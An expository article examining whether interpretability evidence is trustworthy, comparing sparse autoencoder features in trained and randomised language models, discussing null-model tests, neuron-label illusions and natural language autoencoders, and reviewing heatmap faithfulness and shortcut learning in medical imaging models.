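Heap and colleagues worked with Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

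- the ordinary trained model
- a model with every weight replaced by a random number, drawn from a bell curve with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in that part of the network
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place (embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network)
- the model as it stood before training began, known as step 0
- a noise control, which is the trained model with a new random vector in place of the embedding each time a token occurs

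In the three random networks, the word "vegetables" has the same input vector every time it appears. In the noise control, its vector changes each time, so no label should work there.

The researchers scored 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. At every model size, the trained and random networks had similar scores, while the noise control scored close to chance. For the largest model, the researchers also published details of 16 features per version, two from every fourth layer, and the averages below come from those features. Token spread measures how many different tokens a feature responds to, and zero means it responds to only one.

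| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Mean AUROC, all layers | Mean token spread, layers 20 to 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Random weights and embeddings | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| Noise control | 0.49 | 0.50 |

There are too few features for differences of 0.02 or 0.03 in AUROC to be meaningful. Of the 16 features from the trained model, 10 scored above 0.8, as did 37 of the 48 from the random networks, so a score above 0.8 is not evidence that training produced the feature.

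Some of the labels from random networks are odd. One feature's label begins "A set of nouns including core, literature, meals, and fog" and suggests that these words represent central or fundamental things. It scored 0.915. Another feature, labelled as polite expressions of gratitude, scored 0.946, although its examples are words like "couple" and the French "parcourez", which share only the letters "cou". Either the paper pairs some labels with the wrong examples, or the grading can give a plainly wrong label a high score.

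The similarity between trained and random networks did not depend much on how Heap and colleagues trained the SAEs. It persisted with ten times as much text and with dictionaries of different sizes. They also tried a very small dictionary that allowed only four active features at a time. It reconstructed the activations badly, but its interpretability scores were similar to those of the normal dictionaries.

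### Why a random network yields readable features

A random network scrambles its input, but it scrambles the same input in the same way every time. Suppose an activation vector is a sum of a few directions $d_j$ with strengths $z_j$, most of them zero. A layer that multiplies it by a random matrix $W$ produces

$$W\sum_j z_j d_j = \sum_j z_j\,(W d_j)$$

The strengths are unchanged even though the directions are different, so if an original direction represented "vegetables", an SAE can find the new direction, which is active on exactly the same text. Similarly, guided backpropagation gave a recognisable picture in a random network because the random weights preserved structure in the input.

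Real networks also have nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues tested small random networks with a ReLU on artificial data. The outputs were about as easy to describe with a few active features for Gaussian noise as for structured input. Random networks may therefore create some of the apparent structure, as well as preserving structure already in the input. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

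### What did separate trained from random networks

Heap and colleagues suspected that the random networks had only simple features, so they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over the vocabulary. If $p(v)$ is the share of a feature's total activity that falls on token $v$, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

A feature that responds only to "vegetables" has $p = 1$ for that token, so $H = 0$. In the trained models, $H$ rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers combine words into more abstract ideas. In the random networks, $H$ stayed low in all layers.

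One feature in layer 16 of the trained Pythia-6.9B responds to numbers, and most of its published examples are house numbers in European addresses, such as "Hallenbadweg 4". A network has to use the surrounding words to identify a house number. A feature from layer 24 of a random network responds only to the word "vegetables". The number feature scored 0.957, and the "vegetables" feature scored 0.960.

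Token spread alone does not distinguish the trained model from the noise control, which has about as much of it because its features respond to many unrelated tokens. The trained model differs in that some of its features have a wide spread and still fit their labels. Such features are harder to describe, and in layers 20 to 28 the published examples from the trained model have an average AUROC of only 0.75, against 0.86 to 0.93 for the three random networks. Someone using interpretability scores to choose between the networks at these layers would therefore have picked a random one.

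Trained networks had done better in earlier comparisons. In a one-layer language model, features from the random version got lower interpretability scores than those from the trained version. Random networks also did worse when researchers checked features of models trained on chess moves against facts about the board. The chess result makes sense, because no single move in the record shows where all the pieces are. A network has to compute their positions from the sequence of moves, so features that track individual tokens are of little help.

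Other tests on language models also find differences between trained and untrained networks. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, compares the trained Pythia-1B with its untrained (step-0) version. The trained model scored only slightly higher on automatic interpretability but clearly higher on sparse probing, which tests whether a few features are enough to identify a concept such as a text's topic. But the untrained version scored higher on a test of whether removing features affects one concept without disturbing others.

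Retraining the SAE separates trained networks from untrained ones most clearly. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, changing only the random starting point. They counted a feature as stable if a close match appeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable and 10% almost never reappeared. When they repeated this on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply and most features were unstable, although the automatic interpretability scores could still be high.

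Repeatability proved little for heatmaps, because an edge detector gives the same map for every network. It is more informative for language-model features, because the random network fails the repeatability test. But it shows only that something about the trained network makes its features recur, not that their labels are right.

### Randomising the dictionary instead of the model

An SAE has two sets of weights of its own. The encoder decides when each feature is active, and the decoder holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and restricted what the SAE could learn. They mainly used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and built three handicapped SAEs:

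- Frozen decoder: the feature directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder's weights stay random, so the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

If the usual metrics measure how well an SAE has learned a model's concepts, a normal SAE should beat all three easily. These are the headline results:

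| Metric | Normal SAE | Handicapped SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (how much of the activations the SAE reproduces) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability (grader's accuracy) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing (accuracy with one feature) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The causal-editing test swaps feature values between two prompts. For example, it replaces some of the values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French.

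The soft-frozen decoder, which accounts for the 0.79 and does best of the three on most of these tests, still has plenty of room to learn, so it is less random than its name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, two random directions are almost at right angles. A feature that starts at right angles to a useful direction can therefore turn until its cosine similarity with that direction is 0.6.

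The fully frozen versions are a stricter test, and some metrics were lower for them. Explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 with a frozen decoder and to 0.60 with a frozen encoder. Causal editing fell from about 0.73 to between 0.57 and 0.63. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on automatic interpretability. Sparse probing was the least sensitive. At one setting, the frozen decoder and the normal SAE both scored 0.70 and the frozen encoder scored 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest this is because, among tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

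The claim that the baselines "match" normal SAEs holds for the soft-frozen version and, on sparse probing, for the frozen decoder, but it is too strong for the rest. Even so, interpretability scores differ by only 0.03 between a normal SAE and one whose directions have to stay near random values, so the score gives a researcher very little help in telling the two apart.

All these SAEs also take the activations of a trained model as input, and those activations already contain learned structure. A frozen decoder can still have interpretable features because the encoder learns when to activate each one. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether Gemma has meaningful concepts, but they bear on whether good scores show that an SAE has found the right ones.

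Korznikov and colleagues checked this more directly with artificial activations built from known features. They made up 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four kinds of SAE each explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, the fourth kind recovered 99.9%, while one of the others found just 3 of the 3,200. An SAE can therefore reproduce activations fairly well using mostly the wrong features. The missing rare features are also a worry for safety work, since a dangerous mechanism might rarely be active.

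### The dead salmon and the random BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the kind of photograph. The analysis tested many small volumes of the brain separately, without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold of $p < 0.05$, a thousand tests on pure noise yield about fifty false discoveries.

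*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has the same kind of problem and demonstrates it on BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then tested whether the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive. Several correlations passed the threshold, and a probe trained on the same activations predicted the sentiment better than chance.

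The correlations are easy to dismiss because they were weak and a standard correction should remove them. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, since a random BERT still carries information about which words a sentence contains. If "terrible" always produces a similar pattern, a probe can learn that the pattern goes with bad reviews. The information is real, but BERT did not have to learn anything for the probe to find it.

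The paper therefore proposes comparing a finding with what the same method finds in null models, and not only with chance. Suppose a method scores $T$ on the real network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ on $B$ randomised copies. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are just enough to pass the usual threshold.

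The researchers tried this with 100 random copies on three probing tasks. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The gap between the trained BERT and the copies widened in later layers, so this doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

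The remaining task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. For this task, the random copies kept the trained embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers lowered that figure to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained model was clearly ahead by the last layers, which is good evidence that it had learned some geography beyond what the embeddings held. Comparing it only with chance would have made that learning look much greater than it was.

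The result also depends on the choice of null model. If Heap and colleagues had used only their noise control, the trained Pythia would have scored 0.85 against the control's 0.49, and the features would have seemed to pass. Researchers can also randomise one block of layers, shuffle the labels, or use a partly trained copy of the model. Each comparison tests something different, so the paper recommends that researchers report which one they used. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to come up with hypotheses rather than test them.

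According to the paper, these checks need not take much computation. That is true of probes, which are quick to train, but each random network needs a newly trained SAE. Heap and colleagues needed about 70 hours on one high-end processor for each version of Pythia-6.9B. At that rate, 20 random copies would take about 1,400 hours, or 58 days, and the models that AI companies sell are much larger. Using one or two random copies would be practical more often. That is too few to give a p-value below 0.05, but it would still have exposed the problem with the interpretability scores.

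### Whether the features of a random network are real

One can object that a random network still computes something. It turns each token into a particular vector and mixes that vector with others, and a feature that responds only to "vegetables" may accurately describe part of this computation. The SAE would then be faithful to the random network, and its good score would be justified. Yona and Greenfeld defended heatmaps in a similar way, pointing out that a random network may really respond to the digit in a picture.

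This seems right for many of the single-token features, but less plausible for a feature that groups "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog". The GPT-2 results also count somewhat against it. If the random network's activations divided naturally into one set of features, the 96 SAEs trained on it should have learned the same ones, and they mostly did not. However, GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and each SAE had only 16,384 features, so the SAEs may have differed because each accurately described different tokens.

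But even if every feature of the random network is real, the scores can't show researchers what a trained language model has learned, because they are just as high for a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues take a similar view in the revised version of their paper. They claim only that high average scores are not enough to show that SAEs have found what trained models have learned, not that SAEs miss it. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs.

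The failure is therefore milder than that of guided backpropagation, whose heatmaps hardly changed when the weights were randomized. With random weights, the features did change, from ones that depend on context to ones that mostly track single tokens, but the automatic scores did not reflect this change. Anyone who reads the features can often see the difference, but people use automatic scores because they cannot read every feature.

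A misleading interpretability score does not make every feature an artefact. The preeclampsia features in Claude 3.5 Haiku became active on a prompt that did not contain the word, so they do more than recognise that token. The evidence for them also comes from experiments in which Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them, rather than from an interpretability score, though such experiments need null models too.

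## Explanations that look right to an expert

Automatic scores for language-model features can be as high for a network that has learned nothing as for a trained one. An alternative is to ask a person who knows the subject, but their agreement measures how plausible an explanation is and may not show whether it is faithful. A radiologist can see whether a heatmap highlights the pneumonia, and most readers can tell whether ten sentences have something in common. To judge faithfulness, they would also need to know what the model relies on, and they usually don't.

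### Heatmaps compared with radiologists' outlines

Heatmaps could help doctors see whether a model focuses on the same areas they do or on irrelevant ones, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. The article covers a 2022 study, led by Adriel Saporta, Matthew Lungren and Pranav Rajpurkar, that measured how well heatmaps locate disease on chest X-rays. The team tested seven methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation, and occlusion, which covers one square of the image at a time and records how the model's score changes.

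The X-rays came from CheXpert, a large public collection. The team looked at ten findings, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, pneumothorax, lung lesions, and support devices such as pacemakers and tubes. Two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, drew the reference outlines on a test set of 668 images. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings, and their agreement with the reference became the human benchmark. The team also released CheXlocalize, a separate set of 234 images with 643 expert outlines, so that others could develop and test heatmaps.

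To compare a heatmap with an outline, software kept the pixels above a brightness cutoff and treated them as the heatmap's own outline. The main measure was intersection over union, the area that two outlines $A$ and $B$ share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The other measure, hit rate, is less strict. A heatmap scores a hit if its brightest pixel lies inside the reference outline. The benchmark radiologists likewise marked one point for each finding.

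Grad-CAM on a 121-layer network, the same design as CheXNet, generally did best. The table compares it with the benchmark radiologists.

| | Overlap (IoU) | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall against radiologists | 24.0% | 29.4% |
| Shortfall on lung lesions, the worst finding | 76.2% | 65.9% |
| Findings on which Grad-CAM did significantly worse | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Findings on which Grad-CAM did significantly better | 2 of 10 | None |

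The most striking case is support devices, which the network detected very well, with an AUROC of 0.969. The radiologists' points landed inside the reference outline more than 90% of the time, but the heatmap's brightest pixel did so only 35.5% of the time.

On consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the heatmaps' overlap with the reference was more than twice the radiologists'. This gap probably reflects disagreement among radiologists more than the accuracy of the heatmaps, because experts often disagree about where a disease ends. The benchmark radiologists' highest overlap on any finding was only 0.720, for an enlarged heart.

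Overlap was lowest for small and awkwardly shaped findings. In the team's regressions, it rose by about 0.57 from the smallest example of a finding to the largest. It fell by about 0.43 from the most compact to the most elongated, and by about 0.26 from the most regular shape to the most irregular. The number of separate patches made no clear difference. The team suspected that the maps were too coarse, since Grad-CAM stretches a 14-by-14 grid over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide. Each cell covers a block more than 140 pixels across, which is far too large to trace a thin tube or a small nodule. A heatmap can therefore score poorly because of its resolution even when it correctly shows the area that mattered to the network.

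### Accurate models with implausible maps

The problem seems to be worse for three-dimensional scans. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues, 2025) compared a 3D ResNet, a standard convolutional network, with a transformer the researchers had designed. They used Grad-CAM to make the ResNet's maps. The transformer's maps showed its attention, which is the weight it gives to each slice of the scan, and to each patch within a slice, when it combines them. A radiologist with five years of experience judged 50 maps per model for each type of scan, without knowing which model had produced which map.

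| Scan | Model | AUROC | Maps marking the right slice | Maps marking the core of the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 3D ResNet | 0.91 | 23 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Breast MRI | Transformer | 0.94 | 40 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Chest CT | 3D ResNet | 0.92 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Chest CT | Transformer | 0.95 | 49 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Knee MRI | 3D ResNet | 0.69 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Knee MRI | Transformer | 0.85 | 47 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

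The ResNet was good at telling cancerous from healthy breasts and malignant from benign lung nodules, but none of its 150 maps highlighted the core of a lesion. On chest CT, the two models' accuracy did not differ significantly, but 49 of the other model's maps marked the right slice, compared with 14 of the ResNet's.

Müller-Franzes and colleagues conclude that the transformer is more explainable, and one radiologist did find its maps more plausible. Attention weights show where the model gathers information. But neither they nor a radiologist's rating can show which information the model takes from there, or whether that information made a diagnosis of cancer more likely.

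Jelitzki, Reichenbach and Windberger (2026), in *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps*, found even less connection between accuracy and plausibility. They trained seven types of network to tell 101 people with schizophrenia from 91 healthy people by their brain scans. All seven averaged more than 70% accuracy, with no significant differences between them. But their Grad-CAM maps differed greatly, and some networks' maps put most of their weight outside the brain.

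The researchers then used the maps to choose between the networks. They rejected four types because too much of the highlighting fell outside the brain, and another because its maps for patients and healthy people had similar centres. In the remaining two, the areas that differed most between the two groups were mainly frontal. Jelitzki and colleagues cite the match with earlier research on schizophrenia as support for their approach.

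That support is weaker than it sounds. The researchers selected networks whose maps highlighted the brain, without requiring them to highlight the regions already linked to schizophrenia. But the earlier research implicates frontal, temporal and subcortical regions, which make up much of the brain, so some match was likely. The researchers also chose networks whose maps differed between the two groups, which made it easier to find group differences afterwards. And the strongest 1% of points in the two networks' maps did not overlap at all. The researchers had to widen the areas to find any overlap.

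They suggest that implausible maps may come from networks that memorised the dataset. That could be right, since 192 brains is a small number to learn from. But the maps could also be inaccurate, in which case they rejected some networks because of a fault in Grad-CAM.

### Bad maps and bad models

Saporta, Lungren and Rajpurkar's team set out the same ambiguity for chest X-rays. A model's reasons can be medically right or wrong, and a map can be faithful or not, which gives four combinations:

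| | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|
| **Model relies on the disease** | Highlights the disease | May miss the disease and make a sound model look faulty, or hit it by luck |
| **Model relies on a shortcut** | Highlights the shortcut, a correct warning | May highlight anything, and hides the fault if it happens to land on the disease |

Three of the four combinations can produce a map that misses the disease, and three can produce one that highlights it. The maps that highlight the disease matter at least as much, because people rarely investigate a map that looks right.

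A little arithmetic shows how far overlap can mislead. Suppose that a model relies on the disease in a fraction $r$ of images, and that a faithful map hits the disease in exactly those images. Suppose that an unfaithful map hits it by luck in a fraction $u$. A hit then favours the view that the map is faithful by a factor of

$$\frac{P(\text{hit} \mid \text{faithful})}{P(\text{hit} \mid \text{unfaithful})} = \frac{r}{u}$$

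If $r$ is 80% and $u$ is 40%, a faithful map is twice as likely to produce a hit as an unfaithful one. If the model mostly uses shortcuts, so that $r$ is only 20% while $u$ is still 40%, an unfaithful map is twice as likely to produce a hit, and agreement with the radiologist is evidence against the map's faithfulness. We can't assume that $u$ is small, because disease tends to appear in the same parts of the chest. In tests by Arun and colleagues, a single average outline used for every patient located disease better than seven of the eight saliency methods.

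So overlap measures faithfulness only when someone already knows what the model relies on, and doctors usually look at heatmaps because they don't know. Overlap is a reasonable measure when a hospital only wants software that points to the lesion, because the hospital can check the location without knowing how the network made its diagnosis. But networks trained to outline lesions are usually a better choice for that job.

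### One neuron, several meanings

Researchers who label a neuron or feature from the passages that activate it most can arrive at different labels when they use different collections of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and looked at neurons in its last layer.

The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described events such as the Battle of Britain. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who looked at only one of these collections would have formed a clear and convincing but wrong idea of what the neuron does.

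To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how each set was chosen. Some sets contained the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, others contained those that most strongly activated a random direction, which mixes all the neurons in arbitrary proportions, and the rest contained sentences picked at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. The neurons the researchers examined averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

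The random directions act as a null model. If random mixtures of neurons yield readable patterns as often as single neurons do, a readable pattern in a single neuron is not evidence that BERT uses that neuron to represent a concept.

The patterns are real, but they come from how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours that resemble one another. The four collections occupy different regions, which a simple classifier could tell apart with high accuracy, so each supplies its own group of neighbours. The number of patterns found also depended on the annotator, with one finding 1.6 per set on average and another only 0.56.

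Some directions kept a meaning across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five equal groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. It did in all four collections for 1.9% of neuron-word pairs. Chance would produce a steady trend in a single collection about 1.7% of the time, and in all four almost never. These trends are hard to find by reading top sentences, because the top ten are only 0.006% of the Quora collection and all come from its extreme end.

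A label should therefore also predict what the neuron does on ordinary text and on other kinds of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion may not affect neurons that promote a particular next token, since they should behave the same way in any context. The top prompts for these neurons came from at least two parts of a mixed text collection, which is better evidence than prompts from only one part, but it still covers only top prompts. The paper also accepts that the illusion could return if a neuron responded most strongly to only one kind of text.

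Automatic grading, which Heap and colleagues used on random networks, also tests a label on passages that do not activate the feature. It would reveal the problem with the "meaning of songs" label only if the test passages came from novels and Wikipedia as well as Quora.

### Descriptions in whole sentences

Some newer methods replace short labels with sentences. They insert an activation from the model under study, the target, into a second language model, which describes it or answers questions about it. In Patchscopes, the second model is often a copy of the target with no further training, and the researcher puts the activation into a prompt such as "The name of the city is". Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) first trains the second model to answer questions about activations.

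The describing model is a language model with its own knowledge, so it could give a fluent, believable answer without using the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the answers depend on the activations at all, using six tasks from earlier work, such as naming a country's currency. With Llama 3.1, LIT answered 64% of questions correctly and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also scored 64% when given the original text without the activations. With Ministral, the text-only version scored 68%, higher than both methods.

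These tasks can't show that a method reads the target's knowledge, because the describing model already knows that the United States uses the dollar. Li and colleagues therefore trained target models on facts about people who do not exist, in three versions:

- In one version, each person's country, food and other attributes fitted their name. LIT identified the country 72% of the time, but the text-only model managed 36% by going on the name.
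- In another, the researchers shuffled the attributes, so a name no longer suggested the right country. LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. The describing model's answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the target had learned.
- In the last, the names and attributes were fantasy inventions. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes, although the target had learned them.

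The zeros alone don't show that the describing model makes things up, because it had not been trained on the invented words and may have been unable to produce them. But Li and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, with a describing model trained on the fantasy people and a target that was not. A faithful description would have contained none of the invented facts, yet Patchscopes gave the "right" answer 24% to 50% of the time, and LIT 12% to 45%. Lucky guesses account for some of these answers, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the invented words could only have come from the describing model.

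The experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Still, a radiologist reading a heatmap and a researcher reading one of these descriptions both see a sensible answer that could have come from somewhere other than the model they are studying.

### Natural language autoencoders

A more recent method tries to tie the description to the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of the target model together at Anthropic. One copy, the verbaliser, writes a few short paragraphs $z$ about an activation $h$. The other, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and produces an estimate $R(z)$ of the activation. The verbaliser earns a reward when the estimate is close. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance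 explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward does not require the paragraphs to be true, or even readable. They contain a lot of information about the target's input, but many of their claims are false. For example, the paragraph for a passage about Korean historical records referred to a particular set of royal annals that the passage did not mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a replication from the MATS research programme's summer 2026 cohort, reports that for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the theme of a text were right, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24%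 of claims about details.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens, which were more often true. They could establish that recurring claims were more often true only for claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. The more interesting claims, about what the model was considering, can't be checked this way. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, has the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", which doesn't reflect this limitation.

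Experiments can test some claims of this kind. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A description of its activations just after the first line suggested that it was already planning this rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model along the difference between the two outputs. With enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though only about half the attempts succeeded. This is good evidence that the description had picked up something the model used, but it supports only the claim about the rhyme, not the rest of the description.

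Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' most serious worry is that the verbaliser could draw inferences that go beyond the activation. One of their own experiments shows how hard this would be to rule out. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on fabricated documents about an Oxford study that never took place. Descriptions of its activations sometimes named the study, although the autoencoder's training text did not mention it. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of that model, so it had learned from the same documents. The name may have been in the activation, or it may have come from the verbaliser's own training. Either way, it can help an investigator find out what the model has learned, but it is weak evidence about what the model was representing at that moment. Li and colleagues could separate the two sources because they gave their models different knowledge.

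Direct questions may encourage more invention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained models to answer specific questions about activations, and simple rewording changed their scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one model came up with an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers consider unprompted descriptions better evidence, because a question gives the describing model a hint about what to say.

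### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

Another weak point is the start of training. Before the verbaliser and reconstructor learn from each other, they learn from summaries in which another Claude model guesses what a language model would be thinking about as it reads a passage. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* examined how much these guesses matter, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

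When every guess ended with a harmless addition, a call for the destruction of Carthage, the verbaliser copied it at first but dropped it within 100 steps of the later training, presumably because the sentence took up space without helping to rebuild the activation.

False guesses did persist in another run, where the researchers asked Claude to make every statement about the text untrue. The finished system still explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the normal one, though only 0.7% of its claims about the text were true. The normal system's share of true claims was also low, falling from 21% to 7.6% as training improved its reconstructions.

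One likely reason is that the descriptions usually quote the last token correctly, even when the rest is nonsense, and the reconstructor can recover much of the activation from that token. The false statements may also vary with the text in ways that the reconstructor learns to decode. In that case a description would contain real information about the activation, but not the information a person gets from reading it.

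The replication used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's run on the same small model, so its figures for false claims are probably too high for larger systems. The Claude Opus 4.6 descriptions were far more accurate, but they reconstructed the activations less well, with an FVE of 0.61. A high reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true, just as a high overlap score doesn't guarantee that a heatmap is faithful.

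## Whether explanations reveal faults nobody suspected

Heatmaps have helped researchers find real faults in X-ray models. In the two best-known cases, though, the models had already done worse at a new hospital, so the researchers knew something was wrong before they looked at a heatmap. Finding a fault that nobody suspects is harder. To test whether this is possible, researchers plant faults in models and see if people or AI agents can find them.

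### Shortcuts in pneumonia and COVID-19 models

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks of CheXNet's design on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai in New York, and tested them on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. The network trained on both systems had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those systems but 0.815 on the Indiana images.

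The network got much of its higher score by recognising which hospital an image came from. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images, so a rule that ignored the image and used only the hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. Zech and colleagues varied the gap between the two rates. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on images from the training hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on images from the training hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana.

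A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. This was a useful clue to how a network could recognise a hospital, but it did not explain the network that diagnosed pneumonia.

The token was also only part of what distinguished the hospitals' images. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with 95% certainty, so the difference extended across most of the image, perhaps because of how each hospital processed or compressed its images. A heatmap can show a person where a token is, but not what is different about the whole image. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency ones without error. Zech and colleagues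 discovered why only when they looked through the images. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with inverted colours.

Heatmaps played a bigger part in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). The team trained models the way several published COVID-19 detectors had been trained, with images of infected patients from one source and images of uninfected patients from another. Any difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The models lost half of their performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. The team saw this drop first and then set out to find the shortcuts, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*.

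The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, arrows left over from journal figures, the edges of the image and the shoulders. To test whether these features affected the model's predictions, the team swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected patient and rose about a million-fold for the uninfected one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of an uninfected patient's image also raised the odds.

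This is a success for heatmaps, and the swaps make it convincing. It helped that the markers were easy to see and obviously had nothing to do with COVID-19, but many shortcuts are less obvious. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that networks can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray using cues that people cannot see. If a model used sex as a shortcut, its heatmap might highlight ordinary-looking anatomy. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise sex in X-rays from elsewhere, so testing at a new hospital might not expose this shortcut either.

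Generated images can make some faults easier to see. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second kind of network to redraw an uninfected patient's X-ray as an infected one, and it often changed the markers as well as the lungs. In *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023), a radiologist identified misleading cues in generated images, such as catheters in images meant to show pneumonia. Three radiologists then found the same cues in a large proportion of the real X-rays. A person still has to inspect the generated images, however, and heatmaps have a similar limitation. *RoentMod* (2025) notes that finding shortcuts with heatmaps requires experts to go through large sets of them by hand.

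### Shortcuts planted in X-ray models

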